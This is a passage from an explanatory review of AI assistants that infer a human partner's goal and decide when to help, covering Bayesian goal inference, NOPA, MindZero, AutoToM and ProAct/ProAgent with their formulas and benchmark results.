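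Training data are also hard to get, since a video of someone in a kitchen shows what she did but not what she wanted. *MindZero* doesn't need goal labels. During training, it rewards a language model for suggesting goals that make the observed actions likely, as estimated by a planner or another language model. The trained model then suggests goals in one pass. *NOPA* combines the approaches differently, using a network to propose goals and a planner to check them against the partner's actions.

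### Hands, blocks and gravity

Most of these methods treat a person as a point on a grid or a list of named actions. That loses information, because how someone moves depends on her body and the objects around her. A route that suits a person on foot may be useless to someone in a wheelchair. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026) built GenEA, a model that includes both the body and the objects. It plans in named actions such as picking up a block, turns each one into a movement of a simulated body with a little random error, and then runs a physics simulation to see whether anything falls. Plans whose movements use less kinetic energy are more probable, as in softmax choice.

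Each of their three experiments had 60 participants. In the first, people looked at pictures of five coloured blocks. In some trials they saw a hand picking up a block and judged which of two arrangements the person was trying to build. In others they saw the arrangements before and after, and judged which of two first actions had led from one to the other. GenEA's answers correlated at 0.88 with the average human answer. In the second experiment, people judged whether someone had used one hand or two to rearrange the blocks, and the correlation was 0.93. In the third, people judged how hard it would be to cross obstacle courses made of platforms, and the correlation was 0.91.

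GenEA matched people's judgments more closely than simple rules (such as counting the blocks still to be moved), GPT-5 (an older general-purpose model from OpenAI), or a version of GenEA without the physics simulation. In one trial, lifting a yellow block lets a leaning black one drop upright into its final place, so one hand is enough, and both people and GenEA slightly favoured using one hand. When the black block tilted further and would not drop upright, both strongly favoured two hands. On the obstacle courses, people and GenEA rated light wooden platforms as harder to cross than heavy stone ones, while the version without physics did not distinguish between them.

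People also took longer to answer when GenEA's probabilities for the two options were close together, which suggests that it partly captures how they reach a judgement. But a high correlation shows only that the model's inferences resemble people's, and both could be wrong about what someone intends. Shah and colleagues gave GenEA the exact position of every block, and participants chose between two goals, far fewer than are possible in a home.

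### Detours, mixed chores and bad priors

In a detour, the partner does something that fits none of the goals, such as going into the hall to look for her phone. Suppose this has a likelihood of 0.02 under all three goals in the worked example. The beliefs then stay at 0.89, 0.07 and 0.04, because Bayes' rule only compares the goals with one another. The warning is in the sum that the helper divides by, which was about 0.34 for the fork and 0.54 for the walk to the table but is now 0.02. A helper that keeps only the final beliefs loses this warning. Even with it, the helper can't tell from the low sum whether the cause is a mistake, an errand or a goal that isn't on the list.

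When a partner interleaves two chores, the helper's belief about her goal keeps swinging while both chores make progress. A single mistake usually causes one swing, after which the belief settles. Say the partner has walked to the table with the fork and now takes an apple, with likelihoods of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.6. The belief in a snack jumps from 0.04 to more than half. Then she takes a plate (0.5, 0.3 and 0.1), and it falls back to about a fifth. A helper that follows this belief could fetch cutlery, put it back and fetch it again.

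Allowing the goal to change, as Baker and colleagues did, only partly solves this. The helper tracks the partner's current goal but treats the half-laid table as abandoned. It is also hard to know how often to expect a change. In the same mazes, the probability of a change after each action that best fit people's judgments was 0.25 when they judged the current goal and 0.65 when they judged in hindsight. The helper can instead add combinations such as "set the table and get a snack" to its list of goals, but the list and the amount of planning then grow quickly.

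A poor prior can outweigh good evidence. If the helper has mostly seen its partner after dinner, it might start with a probability of 0.9 for the dishwasher and 0.05 for each of the other goals. After seeing the same fork and the same walk to the table, it still gives the dishwasher 0.63 and the table only 0.35. A prior of zero is worse, because no amount of evidence can raise it. When a prior is poor, the helper starts out confident over many episodes, and its partner's later actions keep proving it wrong in the same direction.

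Giving every goal the same prior, as the block, maze and kitchen tests above did, favours activities that have more entries on the list. If the list has separate entries for laying the table for two, three and four people but only one for washing up, laying the table starts with a probability of three quarters. Equal priors also give silly goals the same weight as sensible ones. *MindZero* gives the examples of putting food in the dishwasher and laying a table with wildly different numbers of plates and forks, both of which should start with a low probability.

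## Choosing a helpful action while still unsure of the goal

Suppose a helper estimates a 70% chance that its partner is setting the dining table. Whether it should put a plate there depends on how much a right guess would help the partner and how much a wrong one would hinder her.

### When acting beats doing nothing

Let p be the probability that an action helps, B the benefit if it does, and C the cost if it does not. On average, acting is worth p × B − (1 − p) × C, and doing nothing is worth zero. Acting therefore pays only if

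p > C / (B + C)

If a well-placed plate saves the partner 10 steps and a misplaced one adds 15, the confidence threshold for acting is 15/(10 + 15) = 0.6, so a helper that is 70% sure should place the plate. If a mistake would be as bad as adding 1,000 steps, because something valuable might break, the threshold is about 0.99. A helper that used the same threshold for every action would be too cautious with plates or not cautious enough with hot pans.

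Rules like this come from office software. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) uses the example of LookOut, a meeting-scheduling program that had to decide when to step in and when to leave the user alone.

As in the kitchen scene at the start, p can be much higher than the probability of any one goal, because fetching plates helps no matter which table they are for.

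The rule also assumes the helper must act now or never, but a helper can usually wait for more evidence. With the numbers above, acting now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5 steps. Suppose the partner's next action will reveal her goal, but helping after that will save her only 8 steps. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 steps, so the helper should wait even though its confidence of 0.7 is above the threshold. If the delay cut the saving to 3 steps, waiting would be worth only 2.1 steps, and the helper should act now.

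### A decision problem with a hidden goal

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) formalize this problem in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, which extends a 2007 conference paper by Fern and colleagues. They start from a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a task by its possible situations, the actions available in each, the probable results of those actions, and their penalties or rewards. In their version, the partner picks a goal from a finite list and keeps it for the whole episode, while the helper sees the room and everything the partner does but not the goal. The two take turns, and the helper can always pass. The best helper is the one that gives the partner the highest expected total reward.

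Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best strategy for an assistant is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a predictable effect, so no fast solution is known. But their proof uses a partner whose actions reveal almost nothing about her goal until it is too late to help, and most people's actions in a kitchen reveal more than that.

In the worst case, finding the best helper is just as hard even if the partner can ignore bad help without any loss and always accepts good help. But under those conditions, a simple rule is guaranteed to make few wrong offers. Suppose a helper opens doors for a woman walking through a building, always choosing the door most likely to suit her goal. If it opens the left door and she goes right, the goals that the left door suited are ruled out, and only goals that the right door suits remain. If the left door suited at least half of the probability,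 at least half is now gone. If it suited less than half, so did the right door, so less than half remains. Either way, each wrong offer removes at least half of the probability. With eight equally likely goals, the helper makes at most three wrong offers, and with 1,000 it makes at most nine.

This guarantee doesn't cover a plate on the wrong table, which the partner has to move. For such cases, Fern and colleagues score each action by its average value over the possible goals:

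score of an action = sum over goals of P(goal) × value of the action if that were the goal

The value for each goal is calculated as if the helper will know the goal from the next step on. This makes the calculation manageable, but the score leaves out the benefit of actions that reveal what the partner wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still uses this simplification. It is usually too optimistic, but it is exact when each goal calls for a different first action, because the partner's first move then reveals the goal.

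Averaging over goals also helps keep the less likely ones reachable. In mazes with locked doors, *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares a helper that averages over goals with one that draws a single goal at random according to its belief and follows the best plan for that goal. In one maze, the quickest plan for the most likely goal put another likely goal out of reach, but the averaging helper kept both reachable. In another maze, the inferred probabilities were wrong, and the averaging helper failed while the random one sometimes succeeded.

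Fern and colleagues tested their approach on 12 computer science students in a simple cooking game. Each student had to make one of eight dishes from ingredients on two closed shelves. The helper could open shelves, fetch ingredients, mix and heat, but the researchers barred it from pouring anything into the bowl because pouring is irreversible. This ban is equivalent to setting C to infinity in the threshold rule.

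One version of the score assumed that the helper would keep helping after this step. With it, the helper tended to wait until one dish was far more likely than the rest, and it cut the number of actions the students took by 54%. The other version assumed that the partner would finish alone after this one action. With that version, the helper acted sooner and cut the students' actions by 64%. Waiting probably lost little under the first version, which counted later help, and had almost no value under the second. Acting early worked better here, but the helper was not allowed to pour, so a wrong guess did little more than waste a step.

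### How NOPA chooses

A home has far more possible goals than the kitchen game's eight recipes, and the helper has to choose again every time its partner moves. *NOPA*, by Puig and colleagues, handles this by considering only a few goals at a time and looking for actions that would help with many of them.

A neural network first proposes 20 goals. Its input is how the room has changed since the start, expressed as changes in the counts of 136 kinds of predicate, without the order in which they happened. Puig and colleagues trained the network on partners working alone, and a helper would change the order but, they hoped, not the kind of result. But the input also includes changes the helper makes by mistake, so if it wrongly puts a plate on the coffee table, the network could become more likely to propose goals that involve the coffee table.

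For each proposed goal, a planner works out what the partner would do over the next 15 steps. The goal and its plan together make up one guess, or particle. When the partner acts, NOPA drops every guess whose plan does not include that action. It can drop one guess and keep another with the same goal if their plans differ. When no guesses are left, or after 15 steps, the network proposes 20 new goals. The remaining guesses count equally, so the probability of anything is the share of them that include it. This is cruder than the Bayesian updating of the previous section, since one unexpected action can eliminate a correct goal. The new proposals also reflect the partner's earlier actions only through the changes those actions made to the room.

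Next, the helper looks for a subgoal, which is a single relation between objects, such as a plate on the kitchen table or an apple in the partner's hand. The candidates come from the predicted goals, from the predicted steps on the way to them, and from the room as it was at the start. NOPA gives each candidate e the value

V(e) = w_r × p(e) × max(L_M − L_H, 0) − w_c × L_H − w_m × ΔD

Here p(e) is the share of surviving guesses that include e, L_M is the number of steps the partner would need to bring it about, and L_H is the number the helper would need. ΔD is how much further the home would be from its starting state than it is now. The value is the expected time saved, minus the helper's effort, minus a penalty for rearranging the home. The weights w_r, w_c and w_m are 1, 1 and 5. The helper takes the first action towards the subgoal with the highest value, then repeats the whole process.

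In an invented example that leaves out the last term, the helper is unsure which of two tables the partner is setting. If the helper places a plate on one of them, p = 0.5. This would take the partner 40 steps and the helper 12, so its value is 0.5 × 28 − 12 = 2. Handing her the plate is useful for either table, so p = 0.95. This would take the partner 40 steps and the helper 10, so its value is 0.95 × 30 − 10 = 18.5. The helper therefore brings her the plate.

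The formula still contains the threshold rule. Without the last term, a subgoal has a positive value only if p is greater than L_H / (L_M − L_H), which is 12/28, or about 0.43, for the guessed table. But for a wrong guess, this calculation counts only the helper's wasted effort. If the partner needed 20 steps to find and move a misplaced plate, counting those steps would make the guess worth 2 − 0.5 × 20 = −8. The penalty for disorder doesn't fix this, because it is the same whether the plate lands on the right or wrong table.

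The choice also depends on the constants. If something appears in a predicted goal but not in the next 15 steps, NOPA assumes the partner would need 100 steps for it. Using 100 instead of 40 in the example raises the value of guessing the table to 32, more than handing the plate over. This assumption encourages the helper to start on things its partner won't get to for a while, but it also makes guessing look safer than it is.

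### Handing over, waiting and putting things back

These three behaviours suit different kinds of doubt. Handing an object over suits a helper that can tell what the partner needs but not where it goes. The partner makes the final decision, but she needs a free hand and has to attend to the handover for a moment. Handing over can also save time when the helper has no doubt. In one episode, the partner is standing next to the fridge, so the helper gives her the apple and goes to get something else.

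Waiting suits a helper that can't yet tell what the partner needs. NOPA has no special rule for it. An object that is still in its original place counts as a subgoal already achieved, with a value of zero and nothing left to do. When every other subgoal has a negative value, the helper stands still. (A helper that could talk might ask instead.)

Putting things back can make sense for a helper that has changed its mind. Restoring an object saves the partner no time, so the first term is zero, but it makes ΔD negative, which turns the penalty into a reward. If D is the number of objects out of place, putting back a fork from three steps away scores 5 − 3 = 2. From eight steps away it scores 5 − 8 = −3, so the helper has no reason to make the trip.

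Puig and colleagues describe an episode in which the partner is laying the kitchen table for three. At step 2, she walks towards the dishwasher, and NOPA drops the guesses about apples and salmon, which are elsewhere, but the helper doesn't act yet. At step 8, she takes a fork, which makes it very likely that she is laying a table for at least one person. The helper sets off for a plate, although it doesn't yet have any good evidence about which table she is laying or for how many guests. At step 10, she starts walking to the kitchen table, which settles the location. The estimated number of places rises to three only as she fetches more, so the helper never picks up plates that she doesn't need.

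### Online Watch-And-Help

Puig and colleagues tested NOPA on Online Watch-And-Help, the version of their challenge without a recording. The helper starts at the same time as its partner and isn't told which of five types of task she is doing.

| Task | What the goal can be | Number of goals |
|---|---|---|
| Set the table | one to three each of plates, forks and one kind of glass, on the kitchen table or coffee table | 12 |
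| Load the dishwasher | three to seven items from forks, plates, water glasses and wine glasses | 315 |
| Stock the fridge | three to seven items from salmon, apples, cupcakes and puddings | 315 |
| Prepare a meal | one to three each of salmon, apples and one kind of dessert, on the kitchen table, coffee table or stove | 18 |
| Get snacks | a remote control, a condiment and chips, on the coffee table | 1 |

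NOPA has 661 possible goals, which Puig and colleagues put at one or two orders of magnitude more than in previous work. Nearly all of them are ways to fill a dishwasher or a fridge. Once the helper has recognised one of those tasks, the destination is certain, and only the choice and number of items remain uncertain. NOPA's best-known example depends on a choice between two tables, which arises only in setting the table and preparing a meal.

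The training set has 6,000 episodes in five apartments. In each episode, the built-in partner does a task alone. A smaller training set of 300 episodes is for checking how much a method depends on data. The 100 test episodes take place in two other apartments, with the same 250-step limit.

### What the test showed

An oracle helper that was told the true goal reached a speedup of 1.29, meaning the partner finished in about 44% of the time she needed alone. Two equally good workers who split a job perfectly would reach a speedup of 1. The partner's own plans are not optimal, which may explain why the oracle did better.

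NOPA had the highest speedup of the helpers that had to infer the goal. One of the others, the best method from the original challenge, planned for the single most likely goal. Another made a plan for each likely goal and took the most common first action. A third, based on the idea of empowerment, or keeping a person's options open, ignored the evidence about its partner and worked on the most common subgoal across randomly chosen goals. Its speedup was low, which suggests that a subgoal chosen to suit the average partner doesn't help a particular partner much.

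Puig and colleagues also removed parts of NOPA one at a time. Without the check against the partner's actions, the speedup fell significantly, because the helper kept poor proposals and took much longer to reach a fairly accurate guess. Replacing the network's proposals with random ones made goal inference much worse. Leaving out the penalty for disorder mainly made the home untidier. Keeping several guesses instead of one helped most when the network had trained on only 300 episodes and made more mistakes.

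A later paper, *MindZero*, pairs NOPA's helping planner with a language model that proposes the goals. The speedup was 0.191 with several guesses and 0.103 with only one, while a helper with a random goal slowed its partner down slightly (−0.022). Committing to a single guess therefore lost almost half of the benefit, although in this case the researchers had also trained the language model to produce only one. These figures come from 16 test episodes with a different set-up, so they can't be compared with the oracle's 1.29.

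Ten people who had never used the system replaced the built-in partner in a further 40 trials, based on ten of the test episodes. In each trial, a participant worked alone or with one of three helpers: NOPA, the planner for the most likely goal, or a planner with a random goal. Participants were not told which helper they had. The helpers ranked in the same order as with the built-in partner, and NOPA's speedup did not differ significantly between human and built-in partners (p = 0.40). However, with only about ten trials per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

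### A visible home and a predictable partner

NOPA depends on both agents seeing the whole home. If the cabinets were closed, a partner who walked to a cabinet might be fetching a plate or just looking for one, and the helper would have to infer what she believed as well as what she wanted. The helper might also have to search for the plate, so it could no longer calculate L_H from a known route. Real robots also face errors in perception. *Uncertainty-Resilient Active Intention Recognition for Robotic Assistants* (2025) describes a robot that accounts for both kinds of uncertainty and that helped a human worker effectively without explicit instructions, despite noisy sensors.

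The method also relies on a good model of how the partner plans. In the main experiment this model was almost ideal, because the same program predicted the partner's next steps and controlled her. If a person tidies as she goes, or fetches the glasses first when the planner expects plates, her actions won't match the plan for her true goal, and NOPA will drop that goal. The trials with people suggest that the method can still work despite such mismatches, but those people were also doing short tasks with a fixed goal.

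Patel and Chernova make two further objections to methods that infer a goal and then plan for it. First, these methods need a complete list of goals, and past actions labelled with the goals they served. These are easy to get in a simulator but laborious to collect in a home. Second, the methods help only once they have settled on a goal, which may leave too little time to be useful when the list is long. NOPA partly avoids this delay, since it can bring plates before inferring which table they are for. But like the helpers in the original Watch-And-Help, it can't represent a goal that isn't on its list.

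## Using language models to track a partner's goal

The helpers described so far choose from a list of goals that their designers wrote. A language model doesn't need such a list, because it can write a goal like "two plates and a candle on the coffee table" even if no designer listed it. It has also trained on a great deal of text about kitchens, so it starts with some information about which goals make sense, such as that forks go with plates and that people rarely keep a remote control in the fridge. The network that Puig and colleagues built for NOPA had to learn such regularities from thousands of simulated episodes.

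### Answering questions and helping

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people want and believe. Researchers have mostly tested language models on it with questions. A typical question describes a home and what a person has done there so far, and the model has to choose the more likely of two statements about what that person wants or believes.

Helping is harder than answering such a question. The helper has to come up with the possible goals itself instead of choosing between two. It has to do this again at every step, and early enough that there is still work left to help with. Its guess also has to be stable. If a plate is eight steps away, and at each step there is a 30% chance that the helper's best guess changes and sends it somewhere else, it will walk straight to the plate only about 6% of the time (0.7⁸). If the chance of a change is 5%, it will do so about 66%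 of the time.

*MindZero* tests both abilities in a small grid world, where the partner wants to put two of eight coloured objects next to each other. Google's Gemini-3-Flash answered 68% of the two-option questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. But when it tracked the goal for a helper, the helper didn't speed the partner up. Gemini's predictions changed constantly, so the helper kept changing direction and didn't pick up an object before the task ended. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 didn't speed the partner up either, though it had done no better than guessing on the questions.

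### Learning without labelled goals

*MindZero* trains small language models to track goals. In the household version, the model reads a description of the rooms, the furniture and its contents, what the partner is holding, and what she has done. It then writes ten possible goals, each with a list of objects, a destination and a probability.

Since the recordings come without goal labels, the training rewards each set of guesses for how well it explains what the partner did:

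reward = sum of q × log(L × P) − sum of q × log q

Both sums run over the listed goals. For each goal, q is the probability that the model gave it, and L and P are the likelihood and prior from Bayes' rule.

The likelihood L is high when a goal would make the partner's actions unsurprising. A planner calculates L in the grid world, while a much larger language model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, estimates it in the home. On its own, L can be high for goals that are too broad. For example, almost any action fits a goal that includes every object in the kitchen.

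The prior P closes the loophole because the large model also rates how plausible each goal is as a household task, and it gives the everything-at-once goal a low score. In the grid world, all goals have the same prior because no pair of colours is more plausible than another.

The second sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy bonus. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, and it is zero when one goal has all the probability. Suppose, for example, that the model lists only two goals, and that L × P is 0.2 for setting the table and 0.05 for loading the dishwasher.

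| Probability of table / dishwasher | Reward without the bonus | Reward with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| 80% / 20% | −1.89 | −1.39 |
| 50% / 50% | −2.30 | −1.61 |

Without the bonus, the model gets the highest reward by assigning 100% to its best guess, even when the evidence is weak. With the bonus, the best split is 80/20, which matches Bayes' rule for these two goals (0.2/0.25 = 0.8). Training therefore pushes the model towards the Bayesian answer, which the trained model can then give directly. As written, the formula would give an even higher reward for listing the table twice at 50% each, so the training needs some way to discourage duplicates. The prompt does ask for diverse goals.

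For each situation, the model writes 32 alternative answers, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The household training set has only 20 episodes, with 968 steps in total and no goal labels. The small model learns from the partner's behaviour and also, through the reward, from the large model's judgments about what is sensible. If the large model treats chilling glasses in the fridge as an unlikely goal, the small model will probably learn to discount that goal too.

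### How much time the helpers saved

For the household test, the researchers used Online Watch-And-Help and kept NOPA's uncertainty-aware planner, so the helpers differ only in the source of their goal guesses. The small model is Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For the grid world, the researchers used versions of Qwen that can also process images.

| Source of the goal guesses | Speedup in the home | Speedup in the grid world |
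|---|---|---|
| Random goal | −2.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 19.1% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7% | 0.0% |

The trained model's 19.1% is the 0.191 from the previous section. Training greatly improved the small model. It overtook Qwen3-235B, the model that had judged its guesses, with less than a fifth of the computation. Judging whether a goal explains an action may be easier than thinking of the right goal. The small model beat Gemini-3-Flash by only 1.4 percentage points across 16 test episodes, which is too little to show that it is better.

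The researchers ran the large models without extended reasoning to get quick responses. Stronger general-purpose models have come out since, so the results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash don't show the limit of what such models can do.

The contrast between the trained model and the others in the grid world is probably exaggerated, because only the trained model's prompt explained that the partner always picks up the nearer of her two objects first. In the home, a particle filter carried guesses over from one step to the next. The grid-world helper apparently had no such filter, which may partly explain why the large models' guesses were so unstable there.

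Allowing only one guess cut the household speedup to 10.3%. Without the entropy bonus, the speedup fell to 5.2%, not far above the untrained model's, and without the prior, it was 17.0%. The bonus also encourages the model to try varied goals during training, and without it the model may settle on poor ones early. This may explain why removing the bonus did more damage than allowing only one guess.

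Models that answered questions well didn't always help well. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, reached 77.8% on the household questions after training, the best result of the three small models trained this way. When it was trained to help, it achieved a speedup of only 4.3%. At first it couldn't write goals in the required format, so the researchers trained it to imitate a larger Llama model. It seems to have learned that model's poor guesses along with the format.

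### A trial with twelve people

Twelve Johns Hopkins University students took the partner's place in four of the household tasks, working either alone or with a helper that used one of three models. The average speedup was 2.6% with the untrained Qwen3-4B, 19.7% with the trained version and 23.4% with Gemini-3-Flash. The last two did not differ significantly (p = 0.24).

The averages combine tasks with very different results. In one task, people needed 47 steps alone, 58 with the untrained model, 44 with the trained model and 39 with Gemini-3-Flash. In another, the trained model saved more time than Gemini-3-Flash. The reported standard errors, about 6 percentage points each, match the spread between the four task averages, so the comparison effectively has only four data points. The results suggest that the training helps real people too, but four tasks are too few to show that the small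 trained model is as good as Gemini-3-Flash.

### Why these speedups look so low

The 19.1% speedup is much smaller than the oracle's 129% in the NOPA test, but the two tests differ in several ways despite sharing a name and a speedup formula.

| | NOPA test | MindZero test |
|---|---|---|
| View of the home | complete for both agents | partial |
| Test episodes | 100 | 16 |
| Types of task tested | 5 | 4 |
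| Does the helper get a list of task types? | no | yes |
| Result for an oracle | 129% | none reported |

Even a helper that knows its partner's goal can't always shorten the time she spends searching for a plate. It isn't clear how much information the trained model itself lacks. An example of its input lists what is in the fridge and cabinets before the partner has done anything, so she may be the one who does most of the searching. This version has no oracle result, so it isn't clear whether 19.1% is most of the time that a helper could save or a small part of it.

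Other details in the appendix of *MindZero* make the task easier. The main text describes the training and test apartments as different, but the appendix lists one apartment in both sets. The prompt also states that every object goes to the same place, and it restricts goals to five destinations and 11 kinds of object, which don't include candles. The test therefore shows that a language model can use common sense about goals, but not whether it can describe a goal that no designer listed.

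### Methods that reason at every step

Other methods leave the language model unchanged but use more computation each time they infer a goal. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model for inverse planning. The model selects which hidden factors matter, such as the partner's goal or beliefs, generates a few possibilities for each, and estimates how likely the partner's actions would be under each possibility. If the result is too uncertain, the method adds more factors or considers earlier points in time. It made an average of 27 calls to the language model per test question.

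When used in a helper, the method tracks up to 20 possible goals with a particle filter. After each of the partner's actions, it drops every goal with a probability below 10%. At most ten goals can have a probability of 10% or more, so it needs at least ten new suggestions at every step to get back to 20. It must also estimate again how well each goal fits the latest action.

Zhang and colleagues tested this helper on 20 episodes of their own version of Online Watch-And-Help. It achieved a speedup of 27.7%, compared with 6.8% for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that generated 20 goals afresh at each step. A helper with a random goal reached 6.3%, so GPT-4o's guesses barely helped. AutoToM's result is higher than the 19.1% in *MindZero*, but the random helper also did better in this version. Both methods gained about 21 percentage points over the random helper in their own test. This suggests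 that AutoToM's guesses are useful when time is not a constraint, but with so few episodes and different goals, it doesn't show that the two methods are equally good.

The 27.7% speedup is measured in steps, and the virtual home is paused while the helper chooses its next action. A person in a real kitchen would keep working, so the helper would be acting on outdated information about what she was doing. If she waited instead, and each of her steps took one second, an average pause of 0.28 seconds per step would cancel the speedup. Zhang and colleagues left large reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, out of the helping test because they took over a minute per step. At that rate, a 50-step chore would take more than 50 minutes.

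*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method called thought-tracing. It keeps four guesses about a person's thoughts in plain language. After each event, a language model rewrites the guesses and rates how well each explains what the person did, on a scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". When a few guesses have most of the weight, the method copies those and drops weak ones. It also needs repeated calls to the language model at every step, and Kim and colleagues tested it on answering questions, not on helping.

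*MindZero* leaves AutoToM and thought-tracing out of its helping tests because they are slow, and compares them with its trained model only on questions. With Qwen3-4B, AutoToM answered 54.7% of household questions correctly, thought-tracing 54.5% and the trained model 72.7%. AutoToM needed about 14 times as much computation as the trained model, and thought-tracing about 22 times. The highest score was 80.2%, from AutoToM with Gemini-3-Flash. A slow method with a strong model might therefore suit a helper that has time to spare, such as one working out overnight what its partner will want at breakfast. The trained model is more practical for helping someone who is already taking forks out of a drawer.

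Longer reasoning doesn't reliably improve the guess either. Kim and colleagues found that how much a reasoning model wrote did not correlate with its accuracy on questions about other people's minds. On the household questions from *MindZero*, extended reasoning raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 65.0% to 73.5%. But Qwen3-235B used 33 times as much computation when it reasoned first, and its accuracy fell from 54.5% to 54.0%.

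## Deciding from live video when to step in

A robot in a real kitchen has to watch its partner through a camera, and the partner doesn't pause while the robot processes the video. At most moments it should do nothing, so it has to recognize the few when stepping in would help.

### Five decisions

Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, in *ProAct*, split the problem into five decisions. Suppose the camera shows someone lifting a full rubbish bag out of a bin. The helper decides:

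1. whether to act now or wait (act)
2. which task is under way (cleaning the bin)
3. which step the person has reached (taking out the old bag)
4. what she will probably do next (tie the bag)
5. what the helper itself should do (get out a new bag).

Each decision limits the options for the next, so a helper that mistakes the task will look for the current step among the wrong steps.

Zhu and colleagues built ProAct-75, a 2026 benchmark, for these decisions. It has videos of 75 tasks in assistance, maintenance and safety monitoring, with 91,581 annotated steps. About 93% of the annotations are on videos from one existing collection, Ego-Exo4D. The rest cover chores such as packing a suitcase and emergencies such as explosions.

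Every task has a task graph, a diagram with arrows from each step to the steps it makes possible. Where branches meet, the graph shows whether the next step needs all of them or only one. In the graph for changing the bin bag, one branch deals with the old bag and another with preparing a new one, so someone can open the new bag before the old one is tied.

### Taking a different step from the person

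A simple helper would predict the person's next step and do it for her. Here, the robot would reach for the bag she is already holding and get in her way. Getting out a new bag would also be useful and would keep the two of them apart.

ProAct-Helper, the researchers' own system, looks for such parallel steps by measuring how much the two workers mix on each branch. If p is the person's share of the steps taken on a branch so far, the mixing on that branch is

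H = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

H is 0 when either the person or the robot has done all the completed steps on a branch, and 1 when they have split them equally. The system averages H over the branches, giving more weight to those with more completed steps, and picks the permitted action with the lowest average. Suppose the person has lifted out the old bag. If the robot ties it, each has done half of that branch, so the average is 1. If the robot gets out a new bag instead, each branch has only one worker, so the average is 0.

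The rule reduces crowding but doesn't account for how much an action helps. It would also discourage help with jobs that need two people on one branch, such as holding a bag open while someone fills it. When the researchers replayed whole tasks as text, with perfect information about the person's steps, their rule and a simpler greedy rule each saved her 9.868 steps on average. Under their rule, 34% of the robot's actions were parallel, compared with 28% under the greedy one. People and robots can't collide in a text replay, so this test can't measure the benefit of the extra separation.

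### What ProAct-Helper gained

ProAct-Helper is a version of Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model that takes images and text, with further training on ProAct-75. These are its main gains over larger models that received only instructions:

| Measure | ProAct-Helper | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to act (F1, averaged over classes) | 76.6% | 70.4% (Qwen3-VL-Flash) |
| Steps saved per decision | 0.36 | 0.12 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
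| Share of actions that were parallel | 19.4% | 3.8% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

All these figures come from recorded clips. A "saved" step is an action the model chose that also appears among the person's steps in the recording, and no robot carried any of them out. The comparison favours ProAct-Helper, which was trained on the same kind of material, and stronger general models have come out since.

Identifying the current step was much harder than deciding whether to act. ProAct-Helper identified the right step only 20% of the time, compared with 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The camera's position also mattered. On the researchers' own videos, the F1 score for steps was 0.83 from the best of three cameras and 0.45 from the others. A home robot would often have one of the worse views because it can't always stand where it sees best.

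Each decision took about 2.8 seconds. By then, the person with the rubbish bag may have tied it and started on the new one.

### Watching all the time

*Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) deals with the delay by separating when to act from what to do. In its system, ProAgent, a small timing model receives a new observation every 0.2 seconds and outputs either "silence" or "respond". A larger model follows the same scene in the background. When the timing model triggers it, the larger model chooses what to say or which of the robot's functions to use. ProAgent has a standing role, such as a cooking assistant that monitors progress and safety, instead of a task assigned by a user.

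The timing model was trained on 224,268 sequences from 20,258 videos. The labels are based on the whole video, including the outcome, but the model's input stops at the moment of decision, so the model has to learn the early signs of a problem.

Yang and colleagues tested the system in 60 staged cases with Reachy Mini, a small robot. Twenty cases called for guidance during an activity, 20 for a warning about a mistake or danger, and 20 for interaction, where the robot had to notice that someone needed something and engage with them. The timing error is the time between when help was due and when the robot began to respond. The outcome score is the share of required events that occurred with the right content and the right people or objects. The score is zero if the events occurred in the wrong order.

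| Type of case | Timing error, GPT-6-Astra | Timing error, ProAgent | Outcome, GPT-6-Astra | Outcome, ProAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 12.56 s | 1.28 s | 0.759 | 0.910 |
| Warning | 4.08 s | 1.26 s | 0.712 | 0.893 |
| Interaction | 11.06 s | 1.98 s | 0.676 | 0.849 |

ProAgent did better than OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra on every measure, and the gap was widest in timing. For warnings, though, the closest competitor was Google's Gemini 3, with an error of 1.62 seconds.

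Some of ProAgent's advantage probably comes from speed rather than judgement, since a large model may be better at recognising the right moment but respond after it has passed. On 250 questions about recorded clips, with the video paused while the model processed it, ProAgent's timing model responded within two seconds of the right moment 57% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-6 and 80% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. When clips played in real time, GPT-6 took 17 to 20 seconds on average to produce its first words, including network delays, while ProAgent took about one second.

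Open-ended watching is also harder than watching for something specific. On 200 clips, ProAgent's F1 score for timing was 0.42 when it was told what to look for and 0.33 when it was given only a role. With only a role, it made about 11 responses an hour (0.18 per minute) that matched nothing in the reference answers. LiveStar, which had the next-best F1 score, made about 460 an hour (7.65 per minute). Few people would keep LiveStar on at that rate, although some of both systems' unmatched responses might have been useful, since the reference answers don't list everything worth saying.

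The researchers also filmed four staged scenes, separate from the 60 cases. In one, a person sits down holding her lower leg, and the robot approaches and stays nearby. Yang and colleagues point out that approaching someone in pain doesn't show that the robot helped. In another scene, someone about to leave without a phone goes back for it. Since the person, not the robot, fetches the phone, the scene is evidence about noticing a need, not about handling objects.

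### What four seconds mean for a warning

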